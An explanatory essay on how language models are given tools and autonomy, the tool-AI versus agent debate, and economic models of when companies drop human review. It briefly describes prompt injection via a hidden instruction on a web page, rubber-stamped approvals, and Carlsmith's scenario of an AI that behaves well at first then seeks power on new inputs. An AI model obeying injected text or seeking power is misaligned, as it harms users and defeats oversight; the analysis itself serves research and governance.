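# Commercial pressure to give released AI systems more tools and autonomy

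## How a language model is given tools and autonomy

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces, and the weights of a given version normally stay the same after release. The model outputs only text, so it can write useful instructions, but another process has to carry them out. OpenAI made this point in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which announced a way to connect its chatbot, ChatGPT, to outside services.

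AI companies now let language models search the web, run code, operate desktop software and book travel, and some models work for long stretches without anyone checking each step. This fits a prediction made in an old AI safety argument. According to that argument, AI built only to advise will turn into AI that acts, because acting is worth more money, and companies will therefore loosen the limits they set at release. Judging the argument requires knowing what a company changes when it connects a finished model to a browser or lets it act without asking the user's permission.

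### One tool call, step by step

A traveller might ask a chatbot to book a flight from New York to Barcelona on 15 June. The model cannot contact an airline directly, so it relies on a scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that runs its tool calls, returns the results to it and decides when to continue. A tool is any program or service outside the model that the scaffold can run on request, such as a flight search, a browser or a calculator.

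A developer writes a description of each tool before the conversation starts. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, gives an example called searchFlights. Its description contains the name, a short statement of what the tool does and three required inputs: departure city, arrival city and date. The scaffold puts this description into the prompt with the traveller's request. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the descriptions go into the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and developers pay for them as they do for any other text the model reads.

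The model then writes a tool call rather than a reply to the traveller. The call is a structured request that names searchFlights and gives the two cities and the date, but it is still only text. In OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss models, a call contains the function's name, a note that what follows is in the JSON data format, the arguments, and a marker that ends the call. A parser such as vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.tool_parsers.harmony_tool_parser* extracts these parts from the raw output.

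The scaffold then reads the tool's name and the arguments, queries the airlines and adds the list of flights to the conversation. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models. The model receives only the tool's description and the result, not the code behind the tool.

The scaffold then sends the whole conversation, including the flights, back to the model. The model either answers the traveller or makes another tool call, perhaps to a booking tool, in which case the cycle repeats. Anthropic describes the standard program as a loop that runs as long as the model's replies stop at a tool call. The travel example is realistic. Booking.com's *Build a custom integration* shows developers how to connect an AI application to the company's travel service, find the available tools and call them.

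Prompt injection is text that someone places in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model follow that person's instructions instead of the user's. It can work because tool results arrive as text in the same conversation as the user's request. For example, if a hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails, a model that reads the page may write a tool call to forward them.

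### What can change while the weights stay fixed

This loop does not alter the model's weights. A company can also keep the same weights while changing which tools the model can use, which actions need a person's approval, and how long the loop runs.

*τ²-Bench* (2025), a test in which a model plays an airline's customer service agent, illustrates how the tool list affects what a model can do. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists fourteen tools for the role. Six look up direct flights, one-stop flights, flight status, airports, customer details and reservation details. Another six book, cancel or amend reservations or send the customer a certificate. The remaining two are a calculator and a transfer to a human. Without the six tools that make changes, the same model could still look up flights but could not spend the customer's money.

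Approval is a separate setting. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* requires the model to list the details of any booking or change and get an explicit "yes" before going ahead. This rule is an instruction in the prompt, so it works only to the extent that the model follows it. A scaffold can enforce the same rule in code by holding back the booking call until the user clicks a button. A request to approve a single action is called a permission prompt, and under auto-approval, actions go ahead without one. The programming agent Claude Code asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users can turn these prompts off.

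The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or when the scaffold cuts it off. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers and caps the number of rounds. When the loop reaches the cap, it pauses, and the developer's program can resume it by sending the conversation back. Running times vary widely, even within one product. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code and other agents, the median stretch of work between a user's message and the next stop lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026.

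Tools and autonomy can move in opposite directions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) compares a hypothetical agent that has only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised, with one that has many tools but keeps stopping to consult its user. The calculator agent can do less but has more autonomy. A company can therefore treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the model's capability. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar position in *Separating Capability from Permission* while writing rules for AI agents at ExxonMobil. They compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still ask first. In their scheme, capability limits how much freedom an organisation may grant an agent, and the organisation decides how much to grant within that limit.

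### Tool AI, agents and autonomy

A tool AI only gives information or advice and leaves every action to a person. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Autonomy is how much a system may do, and for how long, without a person approving or directing it. A tool AI is a whole system, whereas a model's tool is something the model can call, and an AI with many tools is usually not a tool AI.

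*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent. It contrasts OpenAI's definition, which stresses accomplishing tasks independently, with one from Anthropic that stresses a model's control over its own process and use of tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) calls autonomy a key property of every definition, and adds that a system gains autonomy only as outside direction and oversight become weaker or less frequent. Anthropic's 2026 study, however, leaves autonomy out of its definition and describes an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The study treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, and says it depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and the way the user supervises. This approach is more useful for tracking what companies do after release,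 because it allows the same agent to gain or lose autonomy.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) places agents on a sliding scale of autonomy, and borderline cases suggest that this is right.

Karnofsky's example of tool AI was Google Maps, which plots a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive. A self-driving car may contain very similar route-finding code, but it is an agent because it turns the route into steering and braking. The terms "tool" and "agent" therefore have to describe the whole system rather than the algorithm inside it. Karnofsky likewise specified the complete software package, including the map display, in the passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

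A chatbot with read-only search is harder to classify as tool AI or an agent. The browser that OpenAI built for ChatGPT in 2023 could make only GET requests, which fetch pages, and could not submit forms. The user still made every purchase and sent every message, which points to tool AI. Yet the model chose a series of searches and the scaffold carried them out, which is how an agent works. Fetching a page can also leak private information, because the web address can carry it to whoever runs the site. OpenAI said only that the restriction reduced certain risks. Zheng and colleagues offer a practical test. At one of their levels, a failure is bad advice, which may lead a person to a bad decision, and at the next level up, the failure is itself an unwanted action. Read-only search falls mostly, but not entirely, on the advice side of that line.

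A model can also be allowed to run code in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain a program's effects. OpenAI's 2023 code interpreter ran Python behind a firewall with no internet access. A model there can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again without anyone's approval. That makes it a fairly autonomous agent, though it can act only on some temporary files. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of full autonomy outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they accept that developers may be justified in building fully autonomous agents for closed environments.

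Much depends on what an agent can reach from the environment it runs in. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's claude.ai website runs code in a temporary container on isolated machines that cannot reach the user's files, while Claude Code works on the developer's own computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents a sandbox for Claude Code as a substitute for constant approval, letting the agent act freely within boundaries that the user sets beforehand. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that a sandbox that allows outgoing network traffic can still leak any data the agent can read.

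When a person approves every action unread, it is harder to say how autonomous the system is than whether it is an agent. Formally, the system has hardly any autonomy because it does nothing without consent, but nobody is checking what the model proposes. Feng and colleagues call this danger "meaningless rubber stamping". Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts and that over time people stop paying close attention to them. The 93% alone does not prove inattention, since a careful reader would also accept most of what a competent agent proposes. Still, the autonomy that a product's settings grant can differ a good deal from the autonomy the system has in practice, and outsiders can observe the settings much more easily.

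### Three meanings of "adding tools to a released system"

When someone says that a company has added tools to a system already on the market, the statement can describe quite different events.

A company that adds tools to a released AI system may have kept the same model weights. In that case, a developer writes descriptions of the new tools and extends the scaffold. This is possible because a model that follows written instructions can often use a tool from its description. In the early format documented in Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, developers define the functions in the prompt. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 also relied on documentation that the model read as part of the conversation.

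Or the company may have trained the model further and released the result under the same product name, so users see a new feature in a familiar product. Further training can improve tool use. Anthropic has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with particular tool definitions for running shell commands, editing files and controlling a desktop or a browser. Claude calls those tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it would with equivalent tools written by a developer.

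A company may also put a new model into an old product. For example, OpenAI's tool search function lets a model look up the tools it needs in a large collection instead of reading every description at the start. OpenAI says it works only with GPT-5.4 and later models, so an application built on an older model has to change models to use it.

The argument about commercial pressure is strongest when a company gives a model more tools or autonomy without changing its weights, because an improvement in the model can't explain the decision. The company may still have good reasons, such as new safeguards or months of experience with the model in use. But its pre-release tests may not have covered the new tools, which allow new kinds of errors. For example, a model that could previously only misstate a departure time can now buy the wrong ticket.

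Retraining weakens the inference, because it gives the company a new occasion to test the model, and the company may have added the tool simply because the model had become good enough to use it. Putting a new model in an old product weakens it further, because one can fairly argue that the company didn't loosen any limit but released a different system, with different limits, under an old name. Customers may not notice which of these has happened, and outsiders often can't tell either unless the company states which model a product runs and when it last changed.

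## The argument that advisory AI will be turned into agents

The argument developed during a dispute in 2011 and 2012, when GiveWell was assessing a charity called the Singularity Institute. The institute worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It expected an AGI to pursue goals, and wanted researchers to work out in advance how to make those goals safe. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked the simpler option of building a tool AI.

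### A program that reports its plan

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the result for the user, including A's likely effects and other actions that score well.

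Karnofsky argued that programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all existing software, and so could leave out the instruction to execute. He therefore expected AGI to take this form by default. Such a system would have no goal that it could advance by misleading its user. People could also inspect its reasoning and test a proposed goal on it before building any agent.

But the same separation makes a tool AI easy to convert into an agent, since a programmer has to replace only the last instruction. Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, had already argued over this in a phone call and emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky sketched the adviser as a short program that works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes and reports the action with the highest score. Tallinn replied that anyone could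 attach a trivial "master" program, a loop that repeatedly queries the adviser for the best next action and carries it out. His example was a loop that queries the adviser for the data to send over the internet in order to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

A modern scaffold, with its loop of tool calls, is a harmless relative of Tallinn's master program.

Karnofsky accepted that the conversion would "probably though not definitely" be easy, but he added that a loop that only sends data might achieve less than a well-funded, able-bodied person. The two therefore agreed on most of the engineering. Karnofsky later attributed much of their remaining disagreement to different intuitions about how people would use such a system.

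### Whether anyone would connect it

In the emails, Karnofsky predicted that people would not connect an adviser to something that acts until they were very confident that this was safe. He said that connecting a car to Google Maps, for example, was "neither easy nor tempting" to a reasonable person. Tallinn put the chance at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would both be a harmless adviser and not be used by anyone to create a different kind of AGI.

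Tallinn expected advisory AI to be turned into agents mainly because of rivalry. If several groups had such systems, each would be under enormous pressure to reduce the time its system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered. He argued that the first reckless group to switch on its system would probably use it to develop superweapons and win outright, so there would be no long contest. His answer assumes that one group suddenly pulls far ahead, so it does not apply to a market in which several companies sell similar systems for years.

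Karnofsky returned to the subject in the 2012 post, arguing that anyone who released an AGI as an agent to outrun rivals would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the right response was to put security measures in place to stop them. This is a reason to condemn releasing an AGI that way, but it isn't evidence that people won't do it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, disputed the claim that software normally advises people rather than acting on its own. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without their owners' approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people overestimate how much software asks for their approval because they notice the programs that do, and that in most cases human advice isn't worth the time or expense. These examples show that software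 commonly acts without approval, but they involve narrow, repetitive tasks that engineers can test thoroughly in advance, so they are weaker evidence about a general adviser that faces unfamiliar problems.

Karnofsky also described how a tool AI could gradually gain autonomy. Its operators could let it collect more data on its own by dropping particular steps of human review, once experience had shown that the process worked as intended. So even the main defender of tool AI expected people to loosen some limits, but because of evidence of safety rather than commercial pressure. A record of loosened limits therefore does not by itself show that Karnofsky was wrong.

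### Advice that nobody can check

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered what would happen if a user asked a very powerful tool AI how to prevent human suffering. He argued that the system would probably propose a long series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing a certain sequence of commands, rather than offer a clear choice between killing everyone and curing all diseases. The user would have to rely on the system's own summary of where those steps led. Armstrong concluded that writing a trustworthy summary was nearly the whole problem. For example, if designers define a good summary as one that people will later agree with, the highest-scoring plan may be one that changes people's minds.

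Yudkowsky gave a similar example from biology. A system might report that a certain DNA sequence produces a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could verify by inspection that the protein would fold as predicted.

These safety objections also matter commercially. A person who can't judge a plan catches few errors and adds delay by approving it, so the company has less reason to keep paying for that approval. Armstrong considered a tool AI only slightly safer than an agent. Tool AIs seemed very effective for finding a route between towns, but an agent would be much more useful for complex plans that involve research and experiments.

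In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong proposed a way for an advisory AI to be turned into an agent that doesn't depend on a market. In his argument, the user asks for the best plan that the available resources allow. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more effective than any of the others. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. A commenter objected that someone who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get a route to Timbuktu. A reply defended the argument as holding in a toy example, and said that finding out how far it generalises would be a much longer project.

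Another commenter asked how developers would avoid making a tool AI more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This version of the worry doesn't assume that the adviser is superintelligent or deceptive. It is also closer to commercial practice, where a company can add one tool, see how customers use it and then add another.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies advisory AI as an oracle, which only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the book, lists tools as a fourth type, though an oracle may itself be either a tool or an agent that can act only by answering. Bostrom compares oracles with genies and finds that an oracle's operators can fully apply confinement methods and can sometimes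 easily check an answer that was hard to find. But an oracle could give its operator great power, with little protection against foolish use.

Bostrom also thought that anyone able to build an oracle that answers questions in every field could probably build an AI with a decent understanding of human intentions, which would remove one technical obstacle to building an AI that follows instructions. He also saw a possible safety benefit in agents, since an explicitly agent-like structure can make a superintelligence more predictable and transparent. A developer could therefore choose an agent for reasons other than money.

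### Whether agents also think better

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) made an economic case that advisory AI will be turned into agents. Branwen argued that buyers want results, such as reaching a destination or making a profit, and that advice, such as good directions or a stock tip, is only a substitute. Human approval also limits speed, because a process can't run faster than its slowest step allows (Amdahl's law).

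Branwen used advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers, to illustrate how the human role shrinks. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, they left most of the play to the program and chose among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution dwindled largely to preparing openings. However, chess is a favourable case for automation because the rules are fixed, every game has a clear result, and a lost game does little harm, and an agent that handles a company's payments has none of these advantages.

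The essay qualifies its economic conclusion. Branwen expected people to systematically prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", but accepted that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about systematic failures, such as the hacking of a drone fleet, might slow or even stop their adoption. Branwen wrote that the pressure to adopt agents would remain, which is a weaker claim than that they will be adopted.

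Branwen's second claim, which he considered more important, is that agency makes a system better at thinking. A system can learn and reason more efficiently if it chooses which data to study, how long to compute, and when to consult a database or the internet. In statistics, for example, researchers who can stop a trial as soon as the evidence is clear often need only a fraction of the sample that a fixed-size trial would use.

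In another example, from the mathematics of queues, n customers each join one of n queues at random, and the expected maximum delay grows roughly as log n / log log n. If each customer instead looks at d queues, where d is at least two, and joins the best, the delay grows only as log log n / log d. Nearly all of this gain comes from having two options rather than one. This supports Branwen's claim that choice improves results, but it also suggests that a little choice may be enough, so a developer might get much of the benefit of agency from a few restricted tools.

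Branwen also offered a short proof that an agent can always match a tool AI. An agent can refrain from every action except communicating, and it then behaves exactly as a tool AI would. Let T be the set of all policies, or ways of behaving, open to a tool AI, and let A be the set open to an agent. Every policy in T is also in A. Therefore, for any measure of value V,

max V(π) over π in A ≥ max V(π) over π in T.

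The best agent is at least as good as the best tool AI, because it has every option the tool AI has and some others.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible systems, and training may not find either of them. Branwen noted that an agent needs enough data to learn when it should not act, and a planning horizon long enough to make exploring worthwhile. The two sides of the inequality can also be equal, in which case agency adds nothing. The ability to act also has drawbacks even when the agent doesn't use it. For example, a company that gives an agent access to payments must protect it against prompt injection all the time, including when customers only ask it questions.

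Branwen also uses "action" very broadly. The term includes the attention mechanism, the part of a neural network that concentrates computation on the most relevant pieces of the input. Even today's chatbots that can only give advice have one. An internal choice of this kind needs no permission from a user and can't do things like buy a plane ticket. The claim about intelligence is thus a good reason to give a model search and code execution, which improve its answers, but a much weaker reason to let it spend money or to remove permission prompts.

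### Three routes to agentic systems

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith of the funder Open Philanthropy examined the incentives more cautiously, as one part of a six-premise argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5% and raised it to more than 10% in 2022. His second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning, and strategic awareness, which means understanding the world well enough to predict what gaining or losing power would lead to.

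Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A system that can only answer questions may do this, for example by planning which data to examine and which lines of reasoning to follow, and it could still be a tool AI. Carlsmith's evidence is therefore directly about how systems work internally, and only indirectly about what companies allow them to do.

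Carlsmith described three routes by which developers might end up with AI systems that do agentic planning. First, selling a product or running an experiment requires predicting what different actions would lead to and choosing between them, so an AI that can't do this will be of limited use. Second, even if a task doesn't require agentic planning, the cheapest way to automate it may be to train a general planner and then adapt it. Carlsmith compared this to a market for tables in which the cheapest wood is flammable. Buyers may not care whether their tables burn, but manufacturers still have an incentive to make flammable ones. Third, a system trained only to predict text might develop internal planning because planning helps it to predict, and its developers might not notice.

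Carlsmith gave the most weight to usefulness, and wrote that it would be a substantial comfort if these systems were not uniquely useful. The other two routes depend more on the details of training, while usefulness would give developers a reason to seek agentic systems whatever the training method. Usefulness also bears most directly on commercial pressure, because a company can measure whether customers pay more for a product that acts.

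But Carlsmith also doubted how much agentic planning most tasks need. Translating text and classifying proteins don't seem to need it, and specialised systems may need less of it than general ones. Carlsmith thought that claims of the form "humans do this task using a certain ability, so an AI will need that ability too" have a poor record. People might have expected an AI to need high-level planning to write complex code or play the video game StarCraft, yet in 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that did these things planned at all. Self-driving cars managed with little understanding of the wider situation. Early chatbots support this doubt, since they could explain, translate and draft code without outside tools. The doubt applies less to tasks that consist of acting. A model may be able to describe a good itinerary without human-like planning, but a person or an AI system still has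 to make the bookings.

A developer could also divide an agent's work among simpler systems. To automate a chief executive's long-term planning, one system might generate plans, another predict their effect on earnings, a third predict whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth break the chosen plan into tasks. Together the four behave like an agent, though none of them needs to be one. People could do some of the work, including the oversight, but Carlsmith expected their role to shrink as the systems became faster and more sophisticated, because people would increasingly slow the process down. Eric Drexler, a researcher who proposed building advanced AI as a collection of separate services, disputed this.

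### Limits as a safety measure

Carlsmith's report divides the methods for preventing an AI from seeking power into controlling its objectives, its capabilities and its circumstances. Controlling its objectives means training the system to pursue the right goals, which is difficult to do and to verify. The other two methods can help even if that training has failed. A model that is poor at hacking is less dangerous whatever its goals, and a model without access to email can't send a harmful email.

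Such protection lasts only as long as the limits do. When a company connects a chatbot to a browser and a payment service, it gives the model new options and may remove the limit that had kept a flaw in the model's objectives harmless, even if the flaw has not grown worse. The company also exposes the model to new inputs, such as web pages, emails and error messages, which a chatbot without tools rarely receives unless a user pastes them in. Carlsmith argues that a system may behave well on all the inputs it receives at first and seek power only when it receives a different kind.

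Carlsmith wrote that leaving planning out of AI systems would reduce the risk but substantially restrict what AI could do. If that is right, a company that relies on such limits for safety gives up possible income for as long as it keeps them. A safety case that assumes a chatbot will remain a chatbot therefore depends on a forecast of the company's future decisions.

### The argument in four premises

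None of these authors set out the whole argument in the following form, but their claims fit together into four premises.

1. Value: for many tasks, an AI that acts earns more than one that advises, even after the cost of its errors.
2. Conversion: a developer can cheaply make a model act after releasing it to advise.
3. Competition: when one developer does this, others follow.
4. Weak restraint: security problems, liability, rules and caution do not offset the gain.

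If all four claims are true, developers will loosen the limits on tools and autonomy that they set at release. Competition affects how soon they do this more than whether they do it. A company without rivals would also profit from turning its advisory AI into an agent, but it could wait.

Branwen holds the value premise most firmly. Yudkowsky supports it for routine software and Armstrong for complex plans, while Carlsmith makes a related claim about planning, with the doubts already described. Karnofsky is the main dissenter, because he expected advisory software to be both the most useful kind and the safest. Evidence against the premise would include customers continuing to pay for advice when a comparable agent was on sale, or companies withdrawing agents because refunds, supervision and computing cost more than the agents earned. Heavy use alone would not confirm it, since a company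 can sell an agent at a loss.

Tallinn argued that an advisory AI could easily be turned into an agent, and Karnofsky mostly agreed. Bostrom's remark about oracles only partly supports this premise, because being able to build a second system is different from being able to convert the first. The premise would be doubtful if models needed long and expensive retraining before they could use tools. A subtler problem would arise if developers could connect a model to a booking service in a day but needed years to make its bookings reliable enough to sell.

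Tallinn and Branwen both expected rivals to push one another towards less human involvement, and Carlsmith lists competition among the key risk factors in decisions to deploy. Similar launches within a few months of each other would fit this premise, but they would also occur if several companies' models became good enough at about the same time. A company that brought a launch forward because of a rival's product would be better evidence. A company that held back for a long time without losing customers would be evidence against the premise.

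The premise that restraint will be weak has the least support in these texts. Branwen conceded that law and fear might stop the adoption of agents, and Karnofsky expected people to wait until they were confident of safety. Limits that survived for years despite customers' demands would count against the premise, as would features that a developer delayed or withdrew because of security or liability. None of the authors says how quickly they expect limits to loosen, so a defender can always reply that a surviving limit will fall later. A fair test therefore looks at limits that a company kept when it already had a capable model, a working tool and willing customers.

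Karnofsky's gradual route is harder to distinguish from commercial pressure, because companies loosen limits in both cases, but the order of events can help. A company that gathered evidence that its system was safe without a certain limit before removing that limit did roughly what Karnofsky recommended. Commercial pressure is a more plausible explanation if the company removed the limit first and added safeguards only after something went wrong.

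## Why an AI that acts can be worth more than one that advises

When an AI system only gives advice, a person has to judge the advice and then carry it out. With tools, the system can carry it out itself, and with enough autonomy it can do so without a person judging it first. These two gains need separate estimates.

### How much time a reviewer costs

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most that anyone can gain by speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

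1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times as fast. Suppose a contract takes two hours, one to draft and one for a lawyer to review. An AI that drafts ten times as fast cuts the total from 120 minutes to 66. A perfect AI that drafts instantly still leaves the hour of review, so it can at most double the speed.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies the law to high-frequency trading. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up the trading program can at most double the speed of its decisions, while a rival without a supervisor has no such limit. But without a supervisor, people struggle to find a fault and step in before the losses mount, which is how Branwen explains the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital.

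The law also explains why pressure to drop review grows as models improve. If an AI takes two hours to do a task and a person takes ten minutes to check it, dropping the check saves 8% of the total time. Once the AI takes only two minutes, dropping it saves 83%.

But ratios like these can exaggerate what a customer gains. Suppose an errand takes an hour: 20 minutes to work out what to do, 30 to do it and 10 to check the result. A perfect adviser saves the first 20 minutes, and an agent that still asks for approval saves another 30. Dropping the check saves only the last 10, even though cutting the customer's time from 10 minutes to zero is an infinite speedup as a ratio. The ratio matters in trading, where the fastest firm gets the deal, but the number of minutes saved matters more to someone booking a holiday. In this example, most of the minutes that an agent saves beyond what an adviser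 would save come from giving it tools.

The law also assumes that work stops until the reviewer has finished. A company can often avoid the delay by hiring more reviewers or checking a sample afterwards, but it still has to pay for the reviewers' time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents can produce more code. The company therefore has to decide which actions are worth a reviewer's time.

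### When dropping review pays

Let r be the cost of reviewing one action, including any delay. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, c the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and L the loss from each wrong action that goes ahead. Without review, the expected cost of an action is p × L. With review, it is r + p × (1 − c) × L, because some errors still get through. Dropping review is cheaper when

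p × L < r + p × (1 − c) × L,

which simplifies to

r > p × c × L.

The right-hand side is the average loss that review prevents per action, so review breaks even when an error costs r / (p × c). If an error costs less than this, review costs more than it saves.

Suppose a review costs $1, for a minute of work at $60 an hour, and one action in a thousand is wrong. If the reviewer catches 90% of errors, review is worth its cost only when an error would lose the company more than about $1,100. If the reviewer catches only 15%, that threshold rises to about $6,700. On these invented numbers, a company should let an agent rename files unsupervised but have a person review large payments.

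A more reliable model raises the break-even loss. If only one action in ten thousand is wrong, the loss rises to about $11,000 for the careful reviewer. A company that drops review after such an improvement may simply be responding to lower risk, as Karnofsky expected.

Inattentive reviewers also raise the break-even loss, but a company could make checking easier instead of dropping review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Nearly all evidence of this kind predates agents that work for long periods, and researchers have rarely tested whether it applies to them.

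The rule also ignores the harm reviewers can do by blocking good actions or introducing mistakes. A company should include this harm in r. Branwen argues that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and doubts whether having a human pilot oversee an autopilot makes flying safer on balance.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a more general model in which a worker chooses how thoroughly to check the AI's work. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort catches fewer and costs more. The paper defines a "verification surplus" as the AI's error rate times the chance of detecting an error times the value of correcting it, minus the cost of checking. The surplus also accounts for the chance that a worker who finds an error and redoes the task will fail too.

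In this model, a very small change in the worker's skill or the AI's quality can switch the best choice from checking to not checking at all, even if the worker is fully rational and has no bias towards trusting machines. A company that suddenly stops reviewing an AI agent's work after the agent improves modestly may therefore not be reckless.

### When someone else bears the loss

So far, the person deciding whether to review has borne the whole loss from an error. Suppose instead that a firm bears only a share k of it, while customers or strangers bear the rest. The firm still pays for the review, so it drops review when

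r > p × c × k × L.

The original rule still applies to society as a whole. The table shows the break-even loss for different values of k, again using the illustrative figures of a $1 cost per review and one error per thousand actions. The first row also gives the break-even loss for society.

| Share of the loss that the firm bears | Break-even loss if the reviewer catches 90% | Break-even loss if the reviewer catches 15% |
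|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,111 | $6,667 |
| 50% | $2,222 | $13,333 |
| 10% | $11,111 | $66,667 |

For example, suppose one task in 1,000 contains an error that costs $5,000, and a reviewer catches 90% of errors. A $1 review then prevents an average of $4.50 in losses, so it is worthwhile. But a firm that bears only 10% of the loss saves just 45 cents per $1 review, so it drops the review.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument about the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect the cost of automating a task to fall quickly as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the work stays high because it takes human time. As the gap widens, deploying unverified systems becomes "privately rational", because firms keep the gains but share the risk with others. They propose liability rules that would make firms pay for more of the harm, which would raise k in the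 formula. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large k is for any actual AI company.

A worker's interests can also differ from the employer's. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. The worker also counts the full effort of checking, while the employer counts only 30% of it. The worker therefore has less reason to check than the employer would like.

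The user of a consumer product often reviews the agent's actions and also bears much of the loss from its mistakes, so the demand for more autonomy may come from users rather than from the company. Turning off permission prompts may be sensible while an agent sorts the user's own holiday photos, but it is harder to defend if the agent can email other people or change a shared database.

An AI company may also lose more from a failure than the victim does, if the failure is widely reported and drives away customers. The company would then keep some reviews that society could do without.

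### Errors that spread and checks at the end

The break-even rule treats each action as separate, but an agent that misreads a file may base its next ten actions on the mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a similar model. Let h be the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β a measure of how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, the company should review either everything or nothing. If they do spread and h is less than r, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is

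(r − h) / (2 × β × h),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1.5 and h equal to 30% of r, the company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed and check the other 22%. The model is purely conceptual and its numbers are not estimates, but it makes partial autonomy a sensible place to stop and not just a stage on the way to full autonomy. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) adds that reviewers should concentrate on the work where they improve quality most and spend less time on what the agent already does well.

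Reviewers can also use an agent's recent mistakes as a warning. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of coding agents and a benchmark in which agents face competing goals and constraints. About 3% of the 9,017 scored decisions in the benchmark were failures. In both datasets, knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones, although the paper describes the analysis as exploratory and some of its labels as provisional.

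If a mistake raises the chance of another from 0.1% to 1%, the break-even loss with a careful reviewer falls from about $1,100 to $110. A user might therefore let an agent run alone until it makes an error and then watch it closely for a while. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, a policy that switched between human and AI control did better overall than either alone. Constant human control gave the best final quality, but at the highest cost.

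Agents can also be valuable when a person still checks the final result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If an AI does the middle three steps in a row, the data scientist can check only the report. In the paper's model, checking the report takes the same effort whether the AI did one step or three, but each added step lowers the chance that everything is right. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, for example, all three succeed about 94% of the time.

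A company may give the AI a step that a person does better, because handing the work back would interrupt the chain of automated steps and add another check. In the model, small improvements in AI may change little until reliability crosses a threshold, after which automating much longer chains suddenly becomes worthwhile.

Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in data on which work tasks people give to AI. AI did tasks in unbroken runs more often than would be expected by chance, and among similar steps, it was more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also did. This fits the theory, but it could also happen if companies buy AI for whole workflows at a time.

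A check at the end works best when the earlier steps are easy to undo. The data scientist can throw away a bad report, but it is too late to check a travel itinerary once the agent has bought non-refundable tickets. Research and drafting therefore suit autonomy well, while a series of purchases may need approval along the way.

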